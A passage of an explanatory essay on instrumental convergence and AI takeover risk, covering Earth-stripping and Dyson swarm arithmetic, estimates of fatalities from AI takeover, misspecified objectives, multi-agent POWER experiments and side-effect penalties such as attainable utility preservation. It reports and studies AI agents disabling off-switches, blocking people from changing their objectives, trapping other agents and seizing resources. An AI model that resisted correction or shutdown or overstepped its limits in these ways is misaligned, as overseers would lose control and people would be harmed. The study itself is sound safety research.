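Tipler replies that a machine might gain too little from stripping the Earth to bother. But under Theorem 2, an indifferent agent takes resources from a region for any gain at all. Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore argue that one would have to show that stripping the Earth as well would use more resources than it yields, not just that larger supplies exist elsewhere.

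They think this is implausible, because the Earth is rich in energy. Each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on an average square metre holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy. Burning everything that grows on a piece of land would release about as much energy as the land receives from ten days of sunlight. Over 30 years, the same land receives roughly a thousand times as much. A far-sighted machine would therefore gain much more energy by using a forest's land to collect sunlight than by burning its wood.

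Most of the Sun's light misses the Earth, and a machine could collect it with a *Dyson swarm*, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun. A complete swarm would leave the Earth dark unless the machine left a gap. We can work out how large that gap would have to be. The Earth has a radius R of 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and is d = 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres from the Sun. It catches light over a disc of area πR², while the Sun's light at that distance is spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth's share is

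R²/(4d²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion.

The gap has to move as the Earth orbits. Over a year, it sweeps out a thin band around the sphere, as wide as the Earth looks from the Sun, which is 2R/d radians. A narrow band around the middle of a sphere covers a fraction of the surface equal to half its width in radians, so this one covers R/d, or about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. Keeping the whole band clear would give up nearly 100,000 times as much light as a gap that followed the Earth.

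These figures treat the Sun as a point, but it is more than 100 times as wide as the Earth. A gap near the Sun has to be much wider than the Earth's share of the light for people to see the whole Sun through it. The table shows how much of the sphere would have to stay open if the swarm were at Mercury's distance from the Sun.

| Design | Sun treated as a point | Sun at its real size |
|---|---|---|
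| Gap that follows the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Band kept clear all year | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻³ |

The machine could put more collectors further out to catch most of the light that came through the gap and missed the Earth. It would therefore have to give up at least one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. A simpler design would lose more, though still less than 1 per cent. A clear band would also be awkward to maintain. Any collector that orbits the Sun freely crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit twice on each lap, so it would have to turn edge-on to the Sun or time its crossings for when the Earth was elsewhere.

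In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares give other ways that preserving humans would hinder a machine. Its solar collectors would give off infrared radiation, which would cook the Earth unless the machine aimed it elsewhere. The machine would also start out on Earth, where it could boil the oceans to cool its computers and turn the ground into space probes. Doing without these resources would delay it while distant galaxies moved out of reach. Yudkowsky and Soares still accept that people need very little. Eight billion people at 100 watts each use 800 gigawatts, about two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output, although growing their food takes much more.

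Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that we can't infer from the size of the Solar System that the people in it would be safe. He compares asking a machine to give up one part in 2.2 billion of its sunlight to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would need a reason to pay. Yudkowsky says the comparison is meant to refute only that inference. It doesn't show that a machine would have no reason to give up the sunlight.

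### How little care would be enough

A machine that cared about people even slightly might have such a reason. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay a machine economy's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Either delay would reduce the resources the machine could eventually reach by well under a billionth. An extremely weak preference for human survival could then be enough to stop the expansion from killing everyone.

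The notes list conditions under which a tiny preference would not be enough. Several machines might be racing each other and unable to coordinate, so that any that held back would lose a large share. A machine might never get round to acting on its preference, as often happens with people and organisations. Or it might be impatient.

Foresight matters for that last condition, because delaying everything by a month multiplies its value by the monthly discount factor. With a yearly γ of 0.99, the machine loses about 840 parts per million of the total. For the loss to fall to one part in a billion, the yearly γ would have to be at least 0.999999988. As with the vase on the way to the coin, a more patient machine loses less by sparing something, but it still needs a reason to spare it.

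How strongly an objective must value something to protect it depends on how the objective combines different goods. Suppose a machine with all of the Sun's light could make 10¹⁵ pumps a year, and sparing the Earth meant giving up the minimum share, or 450,000 pumps a year. The machine would spare the Earth if it valued a living Earth as much as a million pumps a year, but not if it valued it as much as 100,000, even though the loss would be a tiny fraction of its output. Theorem 3 compares amounts, so a fixed value that leads a small machine to spare the Earth may not be enough for a large one.

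By contrast, a machine might value each extra pump less as its total grows. If it scores itself by the logarithm of its output, losing one part in 2.2 billion lowers its score by the same tiny amount whether it makes a thousand pumps or 10¹⁵. A small fixed preference for a living Earth would then outweigh that loss at any scale of production.

Redwood Research estimates perhaps an 85 per cent chance that a machine that had seized power would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20 per cent chance that such a motive would not be enough. A commenter who accepted the general argument put the chance that the machine would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. They disagree far more about where this care would come from than about how much it would take to keep people alive. Two possible sources are preferences left over from training and deals with others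 who want humans to survive, neither of which comes from the machine's foresight or its need for people.

A small motive to keep humans alive may also protect very little of what they value. According to the notes, a machine could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, which might take only a trillionth of its resources. The shelter would satisfy a preference for human survival, but the people inside would have lost nearly everything else they valued.

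### Objectives that omit part of what people want

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent has its own goals, which nobody chose for it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) instead starts with a person who tries to tell a machine what to do but leaves something out.

In the model, a person values L features of the world and always prefers more of each. The machine's objective mentions only some of these features. Resources are limited, so the world can't have unlimited amounts of everything. The machine changes the world gradually, within the resource limit, until it comes as close as it can to the best possible score on the features its objective mentions.

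One of their examples is a system that recommends posts to users. People value four things about it: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The total benefit is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are hard to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers tell the system to maximise revenue and engagement.

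In this example, no feature can fall below 0. Revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being start at 7 each. The table shows one path the machine could take.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Machine's score | People's total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the machine helps people a lot. It keeps going after it has stopped helping, because its score is still rising, and it eventually leaves them worse off than before it started.

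The paper's first theorem explains the last row. If the machine settles on a final state, every feature its objective omits will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted feature further and use the freed resources to raise one the objective includes.

The second theorem shows when the harm has no limit. Whichever features the objective mentions, the machine will eventually push people below any given level of benefit, however low, if two conditions hold. At least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough, and no feature can rise or fall without limit while people stay above that level. The second condition is usually met when each extra unit of a feature matters less to people, or takes more resources, than the one before. If it fails, some incomplete objective would not have this result.

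These theorems don't require a far-sighted machine, since one that only made small improvements to its score would reach the same outcome. But the machine does have to keep improving its score to the end. If it had stopped at the second row of the table, it would have been a success. The second theorem also requires features that can get very bad. A trout population can't fall below zero, so the first theorem is the one that matters for the trout.

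The assumption about resources matters more for the protection argument. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that every feature uses up some of the limit, so lowering an omitted feature always frees something for the others. If advertisers left whenever users became miserable, well-being would help to produce revenue, and the machine would have a reason to maintain some of it. The model rules this out, just as the Bit Universe rules out damage to A from burning H. It also rules out features that use none of the limit. If the trout took nothing away from pump production, the first theorem would give no reason to expect them to die. But the more thoroughly a machine uses the river, the less likely it is that the trout take nothing away, since they need clean, cool water and a machine can usually benefit from being allowed to dirty or warm it.

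One of the two remedies the paper considers is to make the machine keep every omitted feature exactly as it was. The machine could then raise its score only by doing people some good, but designers would have to protect a large set of features that they haven't listed and may not know about.

The alternative is to let people change the objective while the machine works. In the example, they could ask for revenue and engagement first, then switch to other features once those two were no longer the most valuable use of resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this keeps improving people's lives up to a point, if the machine doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. Combining the two remedies would lead to the best possible state, under further assumptions about the shape of people's preferences and of the resource limit.

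People must also remain able to change the objective, but the machine has a reason to stop them. Keeping its current goals unchanged, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity, is one of his five instrumental goals.

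## When one agent's options come at another's expense

If the pump-maker stops the townspeople from changing its objective, it harms them for a different reason than it harms the trout. It releases dirty water because cleaning the water takes effort, and it would switch to a cleaner method that took less effort, since it gains nothing when fish die. But it does gain when the townspeople can no longer reprogram it or close its water intake.

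The pump-maker is indifferent to both the fish and the people, but it is a *rival* only of the people. One agent is another's rival if, all else being equal, it would achieve more of its objective when the other had fewer options. An agent that does harm only through indifference will stop once a harmless method takes fewer resources, but a rival has a reason to spend resources on limiting what the other can do.

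Foresight can strengthen that reason, just as it favoured buying the sealed cooling system. Suppose the town closes the intake for a week every summer so people can swim, and the machine makes 3 fewer pumps a year as a result. The machine could install a gate that only it can operate, which would take as much effort as making 60 pumps. Avoiding the yearly loss is worth 30 pumps at γ = 0.9 and 300 at γ = 0.99, so only the more patient machine would install the gate and take the choice away from the town.

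### Two agents on a small grid

After studying single agents in mazes, Harris measured POWER for pairs of agents. He reports that agents whose final goals don't compete still tend to compete over useful positions, "at least, in the settings we looked at".

One agent, H, represents a human, and the other, A, represents a powerful AI. The single-agent formula assumes the best possible choices, but with two agents, each one's best choices depend on what the other does. One could look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither agent could do better by changing only its own. But a game can have several equilibria with different rewards, so POWER would have no single value. Harris avoids the problem by having the agents learn one after the other:

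1. He draws a random reward function for each agent.
2. H learns the best policy for its reward function, meaning the best rule for choosing actions, while A moves at random. This represents people living before anyone has built the AI.
3. He freezes H's policy, and A learns the best policy against it. This represents an AI that learns so fast that people seem to stand still.
4. For each pair of starting positions, he works out the discounted reward that each agent would collect, adjusts it as in the single-agent formula, and averages the results over many pairs of reward functions.

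A's POWER therefore measures how well A could do by making the best choices, while H's POWER measures how well the policy H learned before A arrived works afterward.

On a three-by-three grid, the two agents can occupy 81 joint positions. Harris first gave them identical reward functions. H then had slightly more POWER with A in the centre and itself in a corner (0.921) than with the positions reversed (0.914). A used its freedom to pursue H's goals more effectively than H could.

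With unrelated reward functions, H had the most POWER when it was in the centre and A was in a corner. H had less if A was in the centre too. Across the 81 positions, the correlation between the two agents' POWERs was about −0.5, so positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less.

A machine whose goals are unrelated to a town's can leave the town worse off without wishing to harm it. Suppose a river can settle into any of four conditions, and the town and the machine each value every condition at an independent random number between 0 and 1. If the town chooses, it gets 0.8 on average, by the formula k/(k + 1) for k conditions. If the machine chooses, the town gets 0.5 on average, because the machine's favourite is no better for the town than a random pick.

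Despite the correlation of −0.5, A had almost nothing to gain on this grid by limiting H, and it harmed H more through indifference than rivalry. A's POWER hardly depended on where H stood, apparently because A could exploit H's frozen policy almost perfectly. H's POWER depended on both agents' positions, so H would have had a reason to keep A in a corner.

The result also depends on how Harris assigned rewards. He drew a separate random reward for each joint position, so whenever A moved, the value of every cell to H changed. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own cell, neither could have affected the other on this grid, and the correlation would have been exactly zero. Joint rewards are a reasonable assumption for a town and a factory that use the same river, but not for two neighbours who each care only about their own garden.

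Harris then tested how much the agents' goals had to overlap before the conflict disappeared. The correlation between their POWERs rose to zero when the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2. Harris mixed the rewards so that a correlation of 0.2 meant the agents had identical goals a fifth of the time and unrelated goals otherwise. This is different from a machine that always cares a little about people, and Harris notes that mixing the rewards another way would change the results.

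He also warns that correlation is a crude measure of shared purpose. A's and H's reward functions can agree across most outcomes even when A's favourite outcome, which A will aim for, is one of H's worst. Agents who usually help each other can also compete over particular things. Two friends building together in the video game Minecraft may both gain from most of what they do, but only one can mine a given block of gold.

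### A maze with a dead end

In *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, Harris and Suo (2022) put the two agents in a 31-cell maze, again with unrelated goals. They first let the agents pass through each other, then forbade them to occupy the same cell, so each could block the other's way. The table gives the correlation between the agents' POWERs.

| Discount factor of both agents | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
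|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Short-sighted agents were less in conflict when they couldn't share a cell. When they could, H had more POWER with A beside it in a corridor (0.680) than with A at a junction (0.653), because A had fewer moves in the corridor. When they couldn't, H's POWER fell to 0.640 with A beside it, because A was in its way, but barely changed with A at the junction (0.651). A also had less POWER when it was next to H, so both agents had an interest in keeping apart.

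The far-sighted agents came into sharper conflict over a dead-end corridor in one corner of the maze. A's POWER was highest when H stood in either of two cells there and A was two steps away from being able to shut H in. H had much less POWER in those cells. Here A did gain from a threat to H's freedom of movement, probably because A's reward depended on where H stood. By trapping H, A could keep the two agents in a combination of positions that it valued.

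Harris and Suo tried other discount factors and noticed that this advantage appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9, though they did not publish those runs. Trapping H takes a few steps and may benefit the agent only over many later steps, which a low discount factor gives too little weight to make trapping worthwhile.

The pump-maker could have a similar reason to confine its technicians. It needs them, and it has to offer them good wages if they can leave for other jobs. If it bought the only road out of the valley and closed it, it could pay them less, and a more patient machine would give up more to buy the road. The technicians satisfy premise 2 because the machine depends on them, but that dependence is part of its reason to take away their freedom.

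### How much the maze shows

Despite the trapped agent, the correlations don't suggest that foresight makes agents more hostile in general. The far-sighted pair was less at odds than the short-sighted pair when the agents could share cells, and the two pairs had the same correlation when they couldn't. Blocking eased the conflict between short-sighted agents but worsened it between far-sighted ones. The maze is a counterexample to the claim that foresight always makes agents better for those around them, but it doesn't show how often the claim fails.

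Harris and Suo describe their results as "existence proofs", which show that something can happen, and say they rely on anecdotal examples instead of a systematic study. They ran hundreds of experiments but had room to describe only a handful. They also drew all rewards uniformly from between 0 and 1, but note that real rewards are sparser and that a few are often much larger than the rest.

H's frozen policy is an even more serious limitation. H learned to move around the maze while A wandered at random, so it had never met an agent that might trap it on purpose. Once A has learned to do this, H can't adapt by staying out of the corridor, whereas real people could respond by forming a union or building a second road. Harris agreed with a reader that the model fits a distant future, when AI learns far faster than people, better than it fits the years before then. In early tests, A's behavior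 while H was learning also affected the results fairly strongly.

Thorstad's objection to the single-agent theorems applies here too. A has high POWER near the corridor because agents with random goals would do well there on average, but an agent with one known goal might have no use for a trapped human. Gladstone AI has released its software, POWERplay, so other researchers can test different worlds and goals.

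### When one side's gain is the other's loss

Harris's agents had unrelated goals. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Jacob Stavrianos, whose project Turner supervised, studied players with completely opposed goals. They play a *constant-sum game*, in which their rewards always add up to the same total, c, so one can gain only if another loses.

Each player in the model has a randomly drawn goal. All players act at once, and each one's reward depends on its own goal and on everyone's actions. A player's POWER is the highest reward it could expect by changing only its own action, averaged over the goals it might have. Stavrianos and Turner proved that when the players' rewards always add up to a constant c, their POWERs add up to at least c. The sum is exactly c only in a Nash equilibrium, where every player is already making the best possible reply to the others.

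The proof starts from the fact that each player's best possible reward is at least as high as its actual reward. The actual rewards add up to c, so the best possible rewards must add up to at least c. The difference between the two totals is the amount the players lose through their own mistakes.

Suppose Ann and Ben compete for 10 coins. Each secretly chooses heads or tails. Ann takes all the coins if their choices match, and Ben takes them all if their choices differ.

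| Ann's play | Ben's play | Ann's POWER | Ben's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | Always heads | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Always heads | Random | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Random | Random | 5 | 5 | 10 |

If both always choose heads, Ann wins every time, but Ben could win every time by switching to tails. Each therefore has a POWER of 10, although they could never both collect 10 coins. If Ben chooses at random instead, his POWER stays at 10, but Ann's falls to 5 because she can no longer predict his choice. The total falls to 10 only when both choose at random.

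Stavrianos and Turner suggest that POWER becomes scarcer in this way as agents get smarter and stop missing opportunities. People can benefit from the mistakes of a machine they compete with, but a more skilful machine makes fewer. One reader thought the result was obvious, because when one side plays such a game better, less is left for the other. Turner replied that it was still worth proving with the same notion of POWER that the single-agent theorems use. The theorem covers a single round and has no discount factor, so it applies to differences in skill rather than foresight.

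The constant-sum result also assumes total conflict. Suppose Ann and Ben each chose heads or tails, and each received 10 coins if their choices matched and nothing otherwise. Each would have a POWER of 5 if both chose at random and 10 if both always chose heads, so coordination would raise both players' POWER. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, a follow-up to the constant-sum result, treats shared and opposed rewards as extreme cases of a more general, still hypothetical link between how well agents' goals agree and how scarce POWER is.

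A fixed supply of a resource doesn't make a game constant-sum. *Zero sum is a misnomer* points out that the payoffs in game theory must be utilities, which measure how much each player values the outcome, and that moving resources from one player to another often changes the total utility. If a town and a factory share ten units of water, the town may need the first three to survive and care little about the rest. The theorem then doesn't apply. The two sides may still compete for the water, because a factory that can turn every unit into pumps does best with all ten.

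Turner has since added a warning to the write-up on his website. He now thinks it is misleading to treat a reward function as an AI's goal, because rewards in training shape a system's behaviour but don't necessarily become its goal. The theorem describes players that try to maximise their rewards, and training may not produce such players.

### Whether an instrumental goal brings restraint with it

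John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2025 that pursuing an instrumental goal gives an agent a reason not to obstruct other goals. They imagine someone whose only final goal is to bake a chocolate cake. This person doesn't care whether the oven melts once the cake is done. But fetching cocoa powder is only a means to the cake, so smashing the eggs on the way to the shop would be a mistake, because the cake needs them too.

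They then imagine a chef whose final goal is the long-term success of a restaurant. Baking a cake is now only one of many tasks. The chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so he or she should save ingredients, look after the tools and put the eggs where the other chefs will find them. Since almost every dish needs clean plates and counter space, the chef also has reason to keep both available to colleagues instead of seizing them.

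Wentworth and Lorell draw a hopeful lesson about instrumental convergence from this. If most goals depend on the same few resources, an agent that avoided interfering with those resources would rarely get in anyone's way. They hope that such an agent would be *corrigible*, meaning that it would let people correct it or switch it off. They even suggest building an AI that has no final goal, only the restraint that comes with instrumental goals. They propose this as a research programme, whose first task would be to define that restraint exactly.

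The argument works well inside the restaurant because the chefs share a final goal, and it works inside the pump-maker's factory for the same reason. Suppose a spare generator would let the furnace shop make 3 more pumps or the assembly shop make 5 more. The program that runs the furnaces should leave the generator to the assembly shop. It would do the same even if the town's hospital could use the generator to treat 5 patients, because treating them wouldn't increase the number of pumps.

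Wentworth and Lorell recognise part of this problem, saying that the chef might be perfectly willing to harm a taxi driver in another city. They hope convergence will solve it, since the taxi driver also needs money and energy. But a shared need leads to cooperation only if each side also cares whether the other succeeds. Otherwise it gives them something to compete for. In Harris's small grid, for example, H gained from A's freedom when they had the same reward function and lost from it when their reward functions were unrelated.

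Readers of the proposal raised the same difficulty. One predicted that an AI without final goals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and saw no reason for it to respect agents with other aims. Wentworth replied that it would do so only where this didn't interfere with a wide range of other plans, and that it would make the batteries easy for others to use. His reply assumes that the AI already counts other agents' plans. The chef's restraint came from the restaurant's success, so someone would have to build concern for others' plans into the AI.

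The designers would also have to decide whose plans count. Another reader recalled a camping trip where a friend played loud dance music at night. The other campers thought it harmless because nobody was nearby, but the reader worried about the squirrels and birds asleep in the trees. A third reader observed that the rules that keep a kitchen running do little for the cockroaches.

One reader compared the proposal to a price system in which an AI charges each of its subplans for the resources that subplan takes from the others. Wentworth accepted a version in which the AI would respect the kinds of property rights that suit many different goals. Such prices can guide a single planner well, but if they measure how much one more unit of a resource would add to the planner's own objective, a living trout is worth nothing to the pump-maker unless it helps make pumps. Property rights that covered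 trout would have to give some weight to the people who value trout.

Even a shared goal may not protect everyone who works toward it. Another reader pointed out that a restaurant sometimes closes for renovation, which leaves its chefs without work for months. Like the sealed cooling system, the renovation appeals most to a far-sighted owner.

Dropping the final goal has risks of its own. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that an objective which confuses means with ends even slightly can lead to very poor results. This happens when high-reward states are hard to return to, while other states are easy to return to and yield little reward themselves but lead to more reward.

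A warehouse of steel has these features. Suppose the pump-maker can turn a full warehouse into 100 pumps at once, after which the warehouse takes 100 days to refill. The designers want pumps, but they also give the machine a reward worth 2 pumps for every day it leaves the warehouse full. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, leaving the warehouse full forever is worth 20 pumps, while using the steel whenever possible is worth about 100. With a discount factor of 0.99, leaving it full is worth 200 pumps and using the steel about 158. The more patient machine therefore leaves the warehouse full forever and never makes a pump.

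This example shows that a reward for preserving the means to an end can prevent that end from being achieved, particularly when the agent is far-sighted. It doesn't refute Wentworth and Lorell, who want an AI to leave resources available to others rather than hoard them.

Another approach is to make people's options part of the final goal. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) designs an objective that measures how much power people have to pursue a wide variety of possible goals. It gives extra weight to avoiding inequality and risk, and allows for people not always choosing well. The AI would maximise this measure only "softly", favouring actions with higher scores without always choosing the highest. The paper concludes that this might be a beneficial objective. An AI with this objective would have a reason to leave the road out of the valley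 open even if closing it would save on wages. Whether it also kept the river fit for trout would depend on whether the goals it considered included fishing.

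## Agents designed to preserve more options than their task needs

Designers can't list everything an agent should leave alone, so some have tried rewarding it for keeping options that its task doesn't require. They do this with an *auxiliary reward*, a term added to the agent's objective to shape how it pursues its task. Experiments with such rewards, mostly from 2019 and 2020, are the best evidence that preserving options can protect things an objective leaves out. In some of these experiments, though, the same reward led an agent to work against the people around it.

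### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the fact that designers often get an objective wrong and correct it later. The correction comes too late if the machine has already wrecked the factory. They therefore wanted an agent that would remain able to pursue the right objective before anyone had told it what that was. In their method, *attainable utility preservation*, the agent has a set of auxiliary goals that it never has to pursue, but it loses reward whenever it changes how well it could pursue them. Its reward for each action is

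R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

- R(s, a) is the task's own reward for taking action a in state s.
- Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then did its best at that goal.
- ∅ is the action of doing nothing.
- λ sets the size of the penalty.

Both sums run over all the auxiliary goals. Suppose the pump-maker has three of them and could score 10 on each if it did nothing.

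| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Release hot water | Take over the town's power station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breed trout | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Run a swimming pool | 10 | 6 | 15 |
| Make steel | 10 | 10 | 15 |

Releasing hot water changes the scores by a total of 14 out of 30. With λ = 0.6, the penalty is 0.28, so the machine releases the water only if the extra pumps increase its reward by more than that. Taking over the power station changes the scores by 15 and brings a penalty of 0.30, even though every change is an improvement.

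Turner and his co-authors penalised gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve goals, because a penalty for losses alone would not discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, disabling the switch improves the agent's prospects for almost every goal.

They tested the method in five small grids, usually with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. They also tried versions that changed one part of the design.

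| Test | Ordinary agent | Full method | Penalty for losses only | Comparison with the starting state | Comparison with never having acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal without wedging a crate in a corner | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Reach a goal without bumping into a person | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Leave an off-switch alone | fail | pass | fail | fail | pass |
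| Rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and not put it back | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Let a moving pallet reach a person | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |

The last two columns show why the *baseline* matters. The baseline is what the penalty compares the agent's actions with, usually what would have happened if the agent had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing. The full method compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent blocked the pallet, because the pallet's arrival would have counted as a change. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken in that world.

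Even the full method passed the off-switch test only when the agent could look several steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid. A version without such a model disabled the switch, because shutdown was still two steps away and the immediate effect on its auxiliary goals seemed small. Reaching the goal ended the episode and every chance to pursue an auxiliary goal, so when λ, which sets the size of the penalty, was above 1, the penalty outweighed the reward and the agent never finished its task.

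Foresight helps the agent distinguish a delay from a permanent loss. Suppose an auxiliary goal is to reach a certain cell. Walking two steps away multiplies the value of that goal by γ², while blocking the only path to the cell reduces it to zero. At a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the walk removes 75 per cent of the value, so the penalty for walking is almost as large as the penalty for permanent damage. At γ = 0.996, the walk removes less than 1 per cent. Turner and colleagues found that low discount factors penalised ordinary movement heavily, and that the agent did best in the crate test at about 0.996. In these tests, however, the agent had a reason to avoid permanent loss only because its designers had added the penalty.

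### SafeLife

Those grids had only dozens of possible states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a set of test worlds with billions of possible states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that come alive, survive or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent moves through the grid and can create or destroy the cells next to it. It earns reward for tasks such as building grey cells in marked places or removing red ones.

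The grid also contains green patterns, which earn the agent nothing and, like the trout, are third-party goods. Many are so fragile that disturbing one cell can set off a long chain of changes. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of a run with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing.

Random goals like the earlier ones would have taken far too long to learn in such a large world, so the agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps and collected pictures of its surroundings. A neural network then learned to compress each picture into a single number, which became the reward for one auxiliary goal. Nobody chose what the number should represent. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could do at this goal, then 3.9 million steps learning its task with the penalty in place. The table compares this agent with one that used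 the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Reward, compared with the ordinary agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build grey cells among more green ones | 63% | lower |
| Build grey cells while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The last result is the most impressive, because that world kept changing on its own. A simpler method, which penalised any difference from the starting state, protected green cells at least as well as the auxiliary goal did in some of the quieter worlds, though it earned less reward. In the changing world, it usually earned no reward and wandered erratically.

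The researchers couldn't fully explain some of the failures in their experiments. In the small grids, more auxiliary goals had led to fewer side effects, but in SafeLife, agents with four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than agents with one. Raising the penalty made the agent more cautious until it stopped moving. Basing an auxiliary goal on a random combination of the pixels, instead of the network's summary, helped little in most tasks but cut side effects by 48 per cent in the changing world.

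The size of the benefit also varied. In more runs on the easiest task, the standard settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28 per cent. In the main experiments, the researchers tested each agent in the worlds where it had trained. When they increased the number of worlds, side effects tended to rise, though even the worst version of the method caused fewer than the ordinary agent. The penalty did nothing to prevent serious mistakes while the agent was still learning.

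### Why random goals help

A goal nobody chose can protect patterns nobody told the agent about, probably because different goals rely on the same features of the world. Spilt paint gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine can't make any of its products. So an action that makes one goal much harder tends to make many others harder too.

Turner and colleagues found some evidence for this in the small grids, where five random goals were enough. If the values of different goals were unrelated, they would have expected to need an enormous number before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects". They suspected that the correlation between the values of different goals also explained why a single goal worked in SafeLife. Nobody has shown how strong this correlation is outside such games.

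The correlation can protect only features that the auxiliary goals depend on. SafeLife's pictures showed the green cells, so a goal based on those pictures could depend on the cells. But suppose the pump-maker's designers gave it 100 auxiliary goals, each to make some other factory product, such as valves or pipes. Making these products would take steel, electricity and cooling water but no trout, so the penalty for killing the trout would be zero.

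Adding one goal that needs trout would not protect them much. If the machine could do equally well at each of 101 goals, killing the trout would reduce the total by about 1 per cent, which at λ = 0.6 is a penalty of about 0.006. Cutting off its own electricity would threaten nearly all of the total. The method gives the most protection to things that are useful for many purposes, so the pupfish that Edwin Pister defended would get very little.

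### The sushi test

Victoria Krakovna and her co-authors at the AI company DeepMind arrived at a similar method from another direction. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reason that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. If it breaks a vase today, it can't put flowers in the vase tomorrow. Their agent therefore earns an auxiliary reward for being able to complete possible future tasks:

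auxiliary reward = β × Σ F(i) × γ^Nᵢ

- F(i) is the probability that the next task will be task i. Each task is to reach a particular state of the world, and all are equally likely.
- Nᵢ is the number of steps the agent would need to complete task i from where it is now.
- β is the weight of future tasks compared with the present one.

The agent receives this reward in full when its current task ends, and a fraction 1 − γ of it at each earlier step.

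In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent's task is to reach a goal on the other side of the room. Eating the sushi would rule out any future task that involves it, so the agent goes out of its way to move the dish off the belt. Krakovna and her co-authors call this motive an *interference incentive*, a reason for an agent to stop events or other people's actions because they would reduce its own options. Formally, such an incentive exists if an agent with no task could earn more auxiliary reward by departing from the baseline than by following it.

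They work through a two-state example that we can apply to the sushi. Suppose the next task will need the dish with probability p and an empty plate with probability 1 − p. If the machine holds on to the dish, it can do the first task at once and the second after a delay of one step, which is worth p + γ(1 − p). If it lets the person eat, it can do only the second, which is worth 1 − p. It keeps the dish if

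p > (1 − γ)(1 − p)

At γ = 0.5, the machine keeps the dish only if the chance of needing it is more than one in three. At γ = 0.9, a chance of about 9 per cent is enough, and at γ = 0.99, about 1 per cent. Keeping an option only delays the agent, and a far-sighted agent gives little weight to a delay, so it will take someone's dinner even when it is very unlikely to need it.

To remove this incentive, the researchers add a baseline, an imagined second agent that has done nothing since the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that the idle agent could also have completed it. The idle agent can't use sushi that the person has eaten, so the real agent gains nothing by taking the dish. The researchers prove that this baseline removes interference incentives in any world without randomness.

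The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode. The figures in brackets are for a version that estimates the future-task reward with a neural network instead of calculating it exactly.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box wedged in a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| For being able to return to the starting state | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| For future tasks, without a baseline | 1 (0.64) | 0 (0.12) | 0 (0.22) |
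| For future tasks, with a baseline | 0 (0.05) | 0 (0.12) | 0 (0.22) |

The agent with no auxiliary reward never touched the sushi, because it was irrelevant to the task, but it broke the vase and wedged the box every time. Rewarding the agent for being able to return to the starting state protected the vase but not the box. The agent couldn't get past the box and then restore the original arrangement, so it lost that reward whether or not it wedged the box. Only the future-task reward with a baseline did well on all three tests. In a harder puzzle with three boxes, where the exact calculation ran out of memory, the estimated version still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for the ordinary agent.

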